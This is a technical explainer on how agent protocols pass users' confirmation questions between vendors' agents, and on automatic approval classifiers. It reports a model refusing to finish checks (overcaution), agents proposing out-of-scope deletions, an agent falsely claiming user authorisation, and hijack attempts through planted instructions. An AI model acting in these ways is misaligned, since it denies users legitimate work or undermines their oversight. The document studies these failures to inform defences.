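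However, an open connection lets the agent withdraw a question. If a programmer cancels the database change while its form is still on the screen, the agent MUST cancel the request once it stops waiting for the answer, and the editor SHOULD then remove the form. An AG-UI agent has no message for withdrawing a request after its run has ended. Even if Priya texts that she already knows the arrival time, the request to approve the email stays on the traveller's phone until the traveller deals with it or it expires.

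## What happens to a question that crosses several vendors' agents?

The three protocols can work side by side, according to AG-UI, but a tool's question that crosses all of them has to be converted from MCP to A2A and then to AG-UI, and the answer has to be converted back in the reverse order. Okutomi (2026), in *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols*, points out that existing specifications cover agent tasks, tool calls and human tasks, but not how they fit together when software acts for a responsible person. Each vendor therefore has to work out its own conversion.

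### A €480 question, link by link

This is a constructed example. The companies and wording are fictional, but the fields come from MCP 2026-07-28, A2A 1.0 and AG-UI 1.0.

A small firm has paid a carrier, D, a non-refundable €480 to deliver furniture on Thursday. The firm's office move is delayed by a week, and the office manager asks assistant A to rearrange everything. A gives the job to purchasing agent B, B gives the delivery to shipping agent C, and C calls D's tool, `cancel_order`. Four different companies run A, B, C and D.

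```text
manager's app <-AG-UI-> A <-A2A-> B <-A2A-> C <-MCP-> D
```

D's tool asks for confirmation before it cancels anything, so it replies to C with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "cancel_7731": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Cancel delivery 7731? The €480 you paid is non-refundable.",
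          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "cancel_it": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Cancel and lose €480" }
            },
            "required": ["cancel_it"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "p3Vd...8sQ"
  }
}
```

C has no screen and no user. It keeps `requestState` for later and pauses the task it received from B, which now has this status:

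```json
{
  "id": "ship-9",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "c-1",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "The carrier needs confirmation to cancel delivery 7731 (€480, non-refundable)." }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

B can't decide either, so it pauses its own task, `buy-4`, in the same way. Its AI model shortens the text to "Please confirm cancellation of the €480 delivery." A then ends its run with an interrupt:

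```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "office-move",
  "runId": "run-1",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [
      {
        "id": "q-1",
        "reason": "confirmation",
        "message": "Cancel the €480 delivery?",
        "responseSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "approved": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Yes, cancel it" }
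          },
          "required": ["approved"]
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The office manager assumes that the firm will get its money back and taps "Yes". The answer travels down in four messages:

| Link | Fields that carry the answer |
|---|---|
| App to A | `resume` with `interruptId: "q-1"`, `status: "resolved"`, `payload: {"approved": true}` |
| A to B | A message with `taskId: "buy-4"` and the text "Yes, cancel it." |
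| B to C | A message with `taskId: "ship-9"` and the text "Confirmed." |
| C to D | The original tool call again, with `requestState` and `inputResponses: {"cancel_7731": {"action": "accept", "content": {"cancel_it": true}}}` |

D checks the state, cancels the delivery and keeps the €480. D has received a valid approval, but the office manager never saw the sentence that the approval applies to.

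B didn't break any A2A rule by shortening the question. MCP requires the client to make clear which server sent the request, but the client here is C, which has no screen. A's app has one, but it isn't an MCP client for this question.

The question also passed through four identifiers: `cancel_7731`, `ship-9`, `buy-4` and `q-1`. A, B and C must each store how the identifier on one side maps to the identifier on the other. If B restarts and loses the link between `ship-9` and `buy-4`, the office manager's answer reaches B but goes no further.

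### What each link can lose

| | D to C: MCP 2026-07-28 | C to B, and B to A: A2A 1.0 | A to the app: AG-UI 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's identity | C has D's address and must make clear who is asking | Each client can identify only the agent it called; D's name survives only if C and B pass it on | No standard field for a name; A may not have D's name anyway |
| Exact wording | Required `message` | Optional free text, which each agent may rewrite | Optional `message`, which A may rewrite |
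| Answer schema | `requestedSchema`, a flat form | No standard field; the choices become a sentence | `responseSchema`, which A has to reconstruct from that sentence |
| Expiry | Sealed inside `requestState`, where C must not look | No field | `expiresAt`, but A has no date to put in it |
| Refusing or dismissing | Separate actions, `decline` and `cancel` | Free text, or no reply at all | A refusal goes in `payload`; a dismissal has the status `cancelled` |

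The question loses the most information at the A2A links. AG-UI has fields for the wording, the form and the deadline, but agent A can fill them only with what agent B sent.

Suppose the office manager closes the prompt without answering. The app sends `cancelled`. A2A has no equivalent, so A writes "The user did not confirm." B shortens this to "Not confirmed", and C sends D a `decline`. D now has a record of an explicit refusal that nobody made, and it may not ask again.

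The word "cancel" is also ambiguous in this example. To cancel the delivery, C has to send the action `accept`. The action `cancel` dismisses the question and leaves the order in place. If the office manager types "Cancel" into a text box, three AI models in a row have to interpret that word correctly.

Another loss occurs when B has several questions at once, because an A2A task has one status with at most one message. If C asks about the €480 while a payment agent asks which budget to charge, B has to merge the two questions and later split the reply. AG-UI could display them as separate interrupts, but A would first have to split B's message.

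A2A 1.0 does allow a better conversion, because a message can contain structured data next to its text. C could attach D's original question:

```json
"parts": [
  { "text": "The carrier needs confirmation to cancel delivery 7731." },
  { "data": {
      "askedBy": "Carrier D",
      "answerBy": "2026-12-07T14:10:00Z",
      "elicitation": { "message": "...", "requestedSchema": { } }
  } }
]
```

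If B copied the attachment unchanged, A could build its form from D's fields. The names `askedBy`, `answerBy` and `elicitation` are invented, so the vendors would have to agree on them. A2A calls such an agreement an extension. An agent lists the extension on its card, and a client opts in when it sends a request. AGNTCY sketches a similar extension that would let a caller name the operation it wants, but says no such extension is registered.

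Under A2A 1.0, an agent that doesn't support a requested extension SHOULD normally ignore it. A single older agent in the middle could therefore turn the question back into prose for everyone above it. B could also alter the attachment without A being able to tell. Okutomi's draft would record each question and response with a digest, a short fingerprint of its exact content, so people could compare the copies afterwards. It doesn't define how to send these records between companies.

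### Can C promise to reach a user?

Before D can ask anything, C must declare in its tool call that it supports elicitation. A desktop app's support depends only on the program itself, but C's depends on B, A, the app and whether the office manager is at work that day.

C has no standard way to find out whether a person is available at the other end. An A2A agent card describes the agent that takes on a task, but C needs information about the client that handed the task over, and A2A 1.0 requests have no field for a person's availability.

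If C declares support but the question doesn't reach the user, D waits for a call that may never come. C could send the action `cancel`, but that would report that the user dismissed a question they never saw. If C doesn't declare support, D can't ask. It may then refuse to cancel the delivery, which is safe but doesn't help the office manager, or cancel it without confirmation, as some of the tools Yao and colleagues examined would.

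An extension would help here too, because clients opt in with each request. B could activate the extension only when A had activated it, and C could declare elicitation only when B had activated the extension. C's declaration would then be backed by a promise from each company in the chain up to the app.

Web pages are harder to pass along. If D needed the office manager to sign in, it would have to check that the person opening the page was the one who started the request. But C, not the office manager, logged in to D, and the office manager may not have an account with D.

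### A hidden deadline and a blocked answer

Suppose D seals its state with a ten-minute expiry, the default in MCP's Python SDK, and sends its question at 14:00. The office manager is in a meeting until 14:20, when the app still shows the question as open because `expiresAt` is empty. The manager taps "Yes" and the answer passes through A, B and C, but D rejects it because the state expired at 14:10. C has to call the tool again, which sends a new question up the chain.

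D could write "Please answer by 14:10" in its message, though B might cut this as well. If D used MCP's Tasks extension instead, C could read a time limit for the whole job in `ttlMs`. C would still have to put it into words for B, and A would have to turn those words back into a time, because the middle of the chain can lack a deadline field even when both ends have one.

AG-UI causes a different delay. Suppose A has also asked a removal firm's agent for a new date, and that agent can hold Monday's van for only ten minutes. If A ends its run with both questions, the app has to submit both answers together. The office manager accepts the van immediately but wants to ask a colleague about the €480, and the hold on the van expires before the colleague calls back.

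If the removal firm's question arrives later, A still can't send it on that thread until the app has dealt with the €480 question. A's developers could avoid this by putting each vendor's questions on a separate thread, since AG-UI's rule applies to each thread separately. The app would then have to gather the threads on one screen, or the office manager would have to look for them.

### Two illustrative calculations

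The inputs to these calculations are assumptions, chosen to show how small losses and delays accumulate.

Suppose A, B and C each forward a question with probability 0.9, independently. The question then reaches the office manager about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each agent also has a 0.9 chance of passing the answer back, the round trip succeeds only about 53% of the time. For 90% of questions to reach the office manager, each agent would have to forward about 96.5% of them. Real failures may not be independent, though. Three agents built with the same framework could share a bug and all fail on the same kind of question.

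If the receiver on each of three links polls every 5 seconds, polling delays the question by up to 15 seconds, or 7.5 seconds on average, ignoring processing time. In the example, B polls C and A polls B. C would also poll D if D had returned a task. The answer travels back down without polling, but the receivers must poll again to learn the result, which can add another 15 seconds.

A fifteen-second delay hardly matters to someone in a meeting, but polling intervals can be much longer. Conductor, a program that runs multi-step workflows, polls every 5 seconds by default, according to Conductor's *A2A Integration*. When it uses webhooks, it still polls every 300 seconds by default in case one gets lost. If webhooks were lost on both A2A links, the question could take ten minutes to reach A, and D's state would have expired before the office manager saw the question.

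### Bridges and gateways

A gateway is a program between two parties that checks, routes or converts their messages. *Deployment Scenarios and Gap Analysis for AI Agent Gateway* (Dunbar and Liu, 2026) examines when gateways offer benefits that agents can't get by communicating directly. What happens to a question meant for a user depends largely on whether the gateway has to convert it.

Relaying a question is easiest for a gateway that uses MCP on both sides. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* describes a gateway that declares elicitation to a tool server only if its own client did, and only for the kinds of question that client supports. C lacks this chain of declared support. Under MCP 2026-07-28, the AWS gateway also forwards `requestState` without storing it. Aklivity's *Elicitation* describes a gateway that follows the pattern from before MCP 2026-07-28 and relays questions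 and answers without interpreting them.

AWS advises server developers to provide a fallback, such as skipping the operation or using default values, for clients that don't support elicitation. D's developers would need to choose carefully, because skipping the operation leaves the delivery in place, while a default of "yes" loses the €480.

Even nearly identical designs need some translation. An empty capability object means "forms only" in MCP 2026-07-28 and "nothing" in version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol. A coding agent that forwards a tool server's questions to an editor therefore must not copy the editor's object unchanged, because an editor that can't show any questions would then appear to support forms.

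Bridges to and from A2A vary more. Conductor works in both directions, using the method names from before A2A 1.0. When a remote agent pauses, Conductor puts the question and the task's identifiers in a workflow step's output, and the workflow can then send an answer on the same task. Conductor also saves the remote task's identifier so it can resume polling after a restart, which would help with B's memory problem.

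In the other direction, Conductor can present one of its own workflows as an A2A agent. In an example from its documentation, a client asks for a dentist appointment. The workflow stops at a step named `ask_preferred_time`, and the client receives the state `input-required` with the text "Workflow is awaiting input", followed by instructions for resuming. The text doesn't mention a time. B at least kept the price, but here the client receives none of the question, so an assistant would have to guess what to ask its user.

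AG2 is a framework for building agents. When its client receives `INPUT_REQUIRED`, it calls a function that asks the local user, then continues the same turn with the reply, according to AG2's *Advanced*. The sample function takes no arguments and displays the fixed text "server asks input>", so a developer who copied it might also fail to show the user the question.

KubeMQ's *Agent-bridge tools* describes four tools that let an MCP client list A2A agents, read their cards and send them messages. To the client, a remote agent looks like part of an ordinary tool. If that agent paused with a question, the client would receive it as a tool result unless the bridge converted it into an elicitation. In that case, the client's AI model would read the question, but the app would have no form to display.

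A gateway can also add its own question. MuleSoft documents a gateway that returns `auth-required` when a request lacks a second access token. The response keeps the task's identifiers and has the role `agent`, so a client could easily mistake it for a response from the remote agent. The client then sends the token inside an A2A message, which A2A 1.0 permits only by prior arrangement.

Support has improved for the last link, to the screen. A developer reported on Agno's community forum that the framework could pause for a person, but that its conversion to AG-UI sent only tool-call events and left out the pause, the wait and the resumption. Agno has since extended its AG-UI support to confirmations, requests for input and feedback. An April demo by Microsoft (2026) streamed a workflow over AG-UI and paused it for tool approvals and for missing information, such as an order number.

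### What has anyone tested?

The most detailed working demonstration covers only the bottom of the chain, where an agent calls a server. In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) built an agent that asks an MCP server, through a gateway that keeps no sessions, to run a script deleting old user records from a production database. The server returns a form with two fields, one to confirm the deletion and one to name the environment (development, staging or production). It also signs the state, and the signature is valid for five minutes. After an operator answers, the agent repeats the call.

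The demo shows that a question and its answer can pass through the gateway as two short, independent requests. The design allows a second copy of the server to pick up the answer, but the demo didn't show this because Caldeira used a single server and simulated the deletion. The demo also had no A2A link, so no other vendor's agent could reword the question.

The A2A project maintains development kits in six programming languages and an integration testing kit, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Integration tests can find messages that one implementation sends and another can't read. They wouldn't necessarily catch B's mistake, because "Please confirm cancellation of the €480 delivery" is a valid A2A message.

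No published test appears to cover a question that crosses MCP, several vendors' A2A agents and AG-UI. One wouldn't be hard to design. The tool at the bottom of the chain would ask a question with known wording, choices and deadline, and the testers would compare it with what appeared on the screen. They would then accept, refuse and dismiss the question in separate runs and check which action reached the tool.

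## Is it a person who answers?

Carrier D cancelled the €480 delivery after receiving the action `accept` and a field set to `true`. The office manager had tapped "Yes", but D would have received the same message if B had answered the question without asking anyone, or if a script at A had answered it.

### What the specifications require

MCP's general rule for multi round-trip requests doesn't require a person to answer. Under MCP 2026-07-28, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources" before it repeats the call. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to the Tasks extension, clients should likewise present a task's requests "to the user or model".

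An innocent explanation is that some of these requests are meant for the client's AI model. The rules for elicitation are closer to what most people would assume, which is that a person answers. They define `accept` to mean that the user "explicitly approved" the request, and the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers describes what such questions need as "something only the user has", such as a choice or a confirmation.

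A client that fills in a form without showing it to anyone arguably breaks the rule that users must be able to review their answers. But the elicitation page doesn't explicitly forbid this, and Model Context Protocol lists "user approval controls" only as a recommendation (SHOULD). The AG-UI 1.0 draft has a stricter rule, which bans reporting an approval that the user never gave.

The answer itself doesn't help the server either. Suppose the rail operator asks the traveller to accept a fare and, in the same reply, asks the client's model to summarise the trip. The client returns both answers together:

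```json
"inputResponses": {
  "fare_terms": {
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "book_it": true }
  },
  "trip_summary": {
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": { "type": "text", "text": "Outward Saturday, one adult" },
    "model": "example-model-1",
    "stopReason": "endTurn"
  }
}
```

The second answer names the model that wrote it. The first has no field for who gave it.

Under A2A 1.0, A and B both passed on the office manager's answer with the label `ROLE_USER`, although their AI models had written the messages. BeeAI's *Awaits*, from the alpha documentation of IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, is more explicit that the answer may not come from a person. It compares the protocol's pauses to "human in the loop" but calls them more abstract, since "the Client does not need to be human". The client could be a person at a screen, another agent or a system calling an API. The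 examples include whether a restaurant is acceptable, which needs a person's opinion, and the user's location, which can come from a browser. "Client in the loop" would also be a more accurate term for most pauses in MCP and A2A.

### Software in the user's place

Developers who use an agent framework usually handle these pauses with a callback, a function that the framework runs when a question arrives. AG2's sample function asks a person, but the framework only requires a text reply, so a function that always returned "yes" would also work. Similarly, once a developer has registered a handler for elicitations in MCP's official Ruby client, the client fulfils each request and repeats the call automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The handler might open a window, look up a saved preference or ask a model.

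Claude Code lets its users automate answers to a server's requests without writing a client. A hook is a script or other action that Claude Code runs at a set point, and Anthropic documents one that runs when an MCP server requests input. In the documented example, an issue-tracking server repeatedly requests the project to use, and the script fills in "DOCS" without a dialog appearing. The debug log records that a hook answered, but the server doesn't receive that log.

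This is a sensible use, since it saves the user from typing "DOCS" repeatedly, and the sample script leaves any other form to the user. But a hook can also call a web service or a tool on another MCP server, so one company's tool can answer a question that another company meant for the user.

A second kind of hook runs after the user has answered and can change the answer before it reaches the server. Anthropic's example expands "alice" into a full email address. The hook also runs when the user declines, and a carelessly written one can turn the refusal into an acceptance. The documentation therefore tells developers to check the original action first.

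Whether a hook's answer counts as the user's depends partly on who wrote the hook. Someone who sets a script to answer "DOCS" has made a choice, but made it before the server sent its request. An employer can also install hooks through settings that employees can't switch off. If one of those hooks accepts a request, the server receives a message meaning "the user explicitly approved", even though the user may never have seen the question.

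Codex has a separate switch that controls whether MCP elicitations may prompt the user, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

### Automatic approval modes

Hooks suit questions with predictable answers. The consent prompts that a host shows before a tool call are more varied, and coding tools have begun to use an AI model to answer them.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The same actions need approval, including MCP tool calls whose annotations require it, but a second agent decides instead of the user. Some requests, such as permission to operate a desktop app, still go to the user. If the reviewer refuses three times in a row, or ten times in the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer,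 which may refuse again if the policy doesn't allow the override.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions in two stages. A fast first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one blocked. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, or a web page might contain an attacker's text. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In headless mode, it stops instead.

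One of these modes is now the default for many users, so software answers their consent prompts unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its paid individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By version 2.1.283, auto was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

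### How people answer

Before these modes, Claude Code users accepted nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its description of auto mode and 97% in August 2026.

The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer would approve 97 of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

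In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

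The testers were not working on their own projects, so they might have been less careful than an engineer whose production database was at stake. Still, the fall during long sessions is consistent with people tiring of answering.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

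An earlier Anthropic study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how this changes with experience. It covered all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

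Anthropic suggested that users were gradually coming to trust the agent. It also noted that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase may have come from people switching to the settings they had always wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the possibility that people keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

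But the experienced users were still paying attention. They also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in more when something looked unusual. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stopping it when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent on one's own screen, but it is much harder for the office manager, who can't watch B or C.

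According to Latent Space, the study also estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some form and that only 0.8% were irreversible. If the second figure is even roughly right, most prompts concern actions the user could undo.

### Do classifiers judge better?

The makers of both coding agents have published error rates for their automatic reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) contains OpenAI's figures. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of three products on software operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In the table, an "overeager" action is one that tries to help by going beyond what the user asked for.

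| Source and product | Sample | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode, 2026 | 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, auto mode, 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured on this set |
| Anthropic, auto mode, August 2026 | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
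| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, three products, November 2026 | 143 out-of-scope and 217 authorised actions | Claude Code 54%, Codex 93%, Qwen Code 80% | Claude Code 37%, Codex 10%, Qwen Code 31% |

The classifier did far better than people on the commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Its performance also did not change with the length of the session.

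Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks turned off, so the models resisted almost all of these attacks on their own, leaving few for the classifier to block.

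The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

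Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. In one of their tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

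Stronger checking models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to complete the second stage of any check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. That is the only reason Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 to 1 out of 24 with this model. Claude Code also blocked many more legitimate actions.

Stating the missing rules worked much better. The three products then approved 8–26% of the same out-of-scope actions and also blocked fewer authorised ones. When the agents repeated the 128 operations tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the rules came from the benchmark's own answers, and real users may describe their wishes less completely.

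A classifier may be better than a tired person at spotting a command that would wipe a disk, but it can't detect a preference that nobody has expressed. For example, a traveller may not want to risk losing £54 if a wedding is postponed. A classifier could still approve the purchase because it is harmless, well within budget and related to the request.

### Fewer questions, if they are the right ones

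Automatic answers can make the remaining human answers better. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them. Claude Code also works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

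Approval prompts need to be reserved for decisions that require a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies, assuming that each prompt makes a user more likely to approve the next. The best policy depended on how quickly users tired, and fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

Another approach is to ask the user about the plan instead of each step, as the coding agent Devin does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. The paper also describes a design that screens actions and asks the user only about the riskier ones. It says this is the only design claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but that no product had adopted it. The last point was already doubtful in May 2026, because Codex's Auto-review had come out in April.

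### Could the server find out who answered?

The simplest remedy would be a field in the answer. This one is invented:

```json
"fare_terms": {
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "book_it": true },
  "answeredBy": "policy"
}
```

The rail operator could then accept a saved preference for the quiet coach but require an answer from a person for a non-refundable fare. The field would also let Claude Code report that a hook had answered.

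However, the client fills in the field and could falsely write "user" to get the ticket. Under MCP, servers are already supposed to check a client's claim about who the user is before relying on it. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an agent claimed that a user had asked it to store something in its memory, and the write went through under every approval design because the policy didn't require approval for it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which proposes checks on agents' work, lists software that claims human authority among the cases a benchmark should include.

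As with tool annotations, one value of the label would be more believable than the other. A client has little reason to report that software answered when a person did, so the server could accept "policy" from any client but treat "user" with more caution.

In a chain of agents, the field would also need an "unknown" value. C receives only the word "Confirmed" from B, so it can't tell D whether a person said it.

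A field in the *question* might be more useful. A request for a project key and a request to give up €480 can arrive in the same kind of form. If D could mark its question as needing a person, a hook could leave it alone, and a client with nobody to ask could return an error instead of guessing. Servers might overuse the mark, since every company tends to think its own questions are important, and users would soon go back to clicking through prompts. Clients would probably have to limit how often they honoured it.

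Neither field proves that a person answered. URL mode comes closest to proof in MCP 2026-07-28, because the user confirms on the server's own web page and the server doesn't have to rely on the client's report. If a Claude Code hook accepts a URL request, the page never opens. A server that checks its own records will find no confirmation and can ask again.

The usual login check in URL mode identifies an account but doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard. Some agents can operate browsers and phones and press buttons meant for people. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied phone agents that answer permission pop-ups themselves. Telling them to consider in four steps whether the task strictly needed the permission almost eliminated unjustified approvals, but the agents also refused many legitimate requests.

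A server could require more, such as a passkey that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, which would be much harder for software to supply. This would also take more effort from the user each time, so it makes sense for the €480 but not for the project key. It works only if the office manager has an account with D. Even then, the passkey would show only that someone had touched a sensor, not that they had read the question. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment were real people, and 910 of them approved the dangerous command.

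## Does the screen show the user what will actually be done?

Even a careful user can judge a request only by what appears on the screen. The description the user approves can differ from the arguments the software acts on.

Suppose the rail operator sells a membership that lets travellers change their tickets. The first month is free, and every later month costs £9.99. The traveller's phone shows "Pay £54 for the 10:40 on Saturday?", while the tool call behind the "Pay" button looks like this:

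```json
{
  "name": "pay",
  "arguments": {
    "fare": "SAT-1040",
    "pay_now": 54,
    "membership": { "first_month": 0, "then_monthly": 9.99, "auto_renew": true }
  }
}
```

Everything in the question is true, yet the traveller would be agreeing to a monthly charge without knowing it. The assistant's AI model might have misread the offer and concluded the membership was free. It might have understood the offer but left out the charge to keep the question short, as agent B did with "non-refundable". Or the rail operator might have worded the question this way to sell more memberships.

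Showing the arguments would solve the problem here, but only because they state the charge. If the call contained `"offer": "F7"` and the terms were in the operator's database, the traveller could read every argument and still not find the £9.99.

### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents, and their requirement was "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that this is never literally true, because a signature applies to the bits of a document and the signer sees only one of the possible representations of them.

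In Estonia, people have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures since the country introduced its ID card. When they sign through a browser extension, the service provider supplies a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and users can't check which document it belongs to. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* calls this "blind signing". This method is convenient, but it doesn't protect users from a provider that supplies the hash of a document they wouldn't have agreed to sign.

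One remedy was to allow signatures only on static formats, such as plain text, whose content can't change after signing. Another was to control the display as well as the data. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer proposed a trustworthy XML viewer that uses signed stylesheets, which determine how the data looks.

A tap on "Pay" isn't usually a digital signature, though some payment protocols for agents now use signed mandates. The old requirement for digital signatures is still a good standard for approval screens. The words on the screen and the arguments sent when the user taps the button should come from the same data, and the user should be able to understand them.

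There are three main ways to produce the screen:

| | Form drawn by the host | A2UI 1.0 | MCP Apps 2026-01-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | The tool server or the AI model | The agent | The tool server |
| Who draws the buttons | The host | The user's app, from its own components | The tool server |
| What a tap sends | The form's answers, or approval of a tool call | An event with data chosen by the agent | Often a tool call written by the page |

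### A form drawn by the host

In an MCP elicitation, the host draws a form that shows the server's words. The host controls the buttons and can check that each answer has the right type, but it can't check whether the question is complete.

In the sample in Model Context Protocol's release-candidate post, the user sees the question "Delete 3 files?", but the file names appear only in `requestState`, which the client must not try to read. A user who answers "yes" approves the deletion without being shown which files it covers. A real server could list the files in its question, but the host can't tell whether the list is correct.

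A consent prompt before a tool call comes closer to the signature requirement, because the host can display the same arguments it is about to send. AG-UI's editable approvals have a similar advantage, since the user sends back the arguments shown in the form. Both fail when the arguments contain an identifier like "offer F7", which means as little to the traveller as a hash.

### Components from an approved catalogue

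A2UI is a format that lets an agent design a screen without sending executable code. The app keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only those. In an example from Google's *Introducing A2UI*, a landscaping customer uploads a photo, and a remote agent creates a form suited to the customer's needs.

Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the payment screen would work like this:

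1. The app tells the agent which catalogues it supports.
2. The agent sends a list of components, including their text and the data that each button should send back.
3. The app checks the list against the catalogue and draws the components in its own style.
4. The traveller taps "Pay", and the app sends the agent an event containing that data.

The agent could define the button this way:

```json
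[
  { "id": "pay_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Pay £54" },
  {
    "id": "pay_button", "component": "Button", "child": "pay_label",
    "action": {
      "event": {
        "name": "pay",
        "userMessage": "Paid for Saturday's train",
        "context": { "fare": "SAT-1040", "membership": "monthly" }
      }
    }
  }
]
```

The app can check that `Button` is in the catalogue and that the label exists. These checks cover structure, so they won't reveal that the label "Pay £54" leaves out a monthly membership.

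The `userMessage` field has the same weakness. It describes the user's action in plain language, but the agent writes it before the user acts. A history built from these messages would show that the traveller paid for a train but would not mention the membership.

A button can also have a separate label for screen readers, which MUST override the visible text. This is useful when the visible label is unclear without the rest of the screen, but a blind traveller and a sighted one could then approve different words.

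A2UI offers a way to meet the signature requirement. A piece of text and a button's data can refer to the same entry in the screen's data, so that the amount the traveller sees is also the amount the agent receives. The specification doesn't require this.

The basic catalogue has no payment component, but the app's developers could add one to their own catalogue. It could require the amount, the payee and any repeat charge, and then generate the sentence shown to the user itself, such as "£54 today, then £9.99 a month from January." The agent could still supply false figures, and the app might not detect this, because the agent makes the actual payment call after it receives the event.

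AG-UI, A2A and MCP can each carry A2UI messages, so the travel company's agent could supply a screen for the traveller's phone if the assistant passed it on. AG-UI has a separate draft for AI-generated interfaces.

### A web page from the server

MCP Apps is an MCP extension that lets a server supply an interactive web page, which the host shows inside its own window. Model Context Protocol lists 2026-01-26 as the stable version, with a later one in draft. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out the process:

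1. The tool's description includes the address of a page, such as `ui://rail/checkout`.
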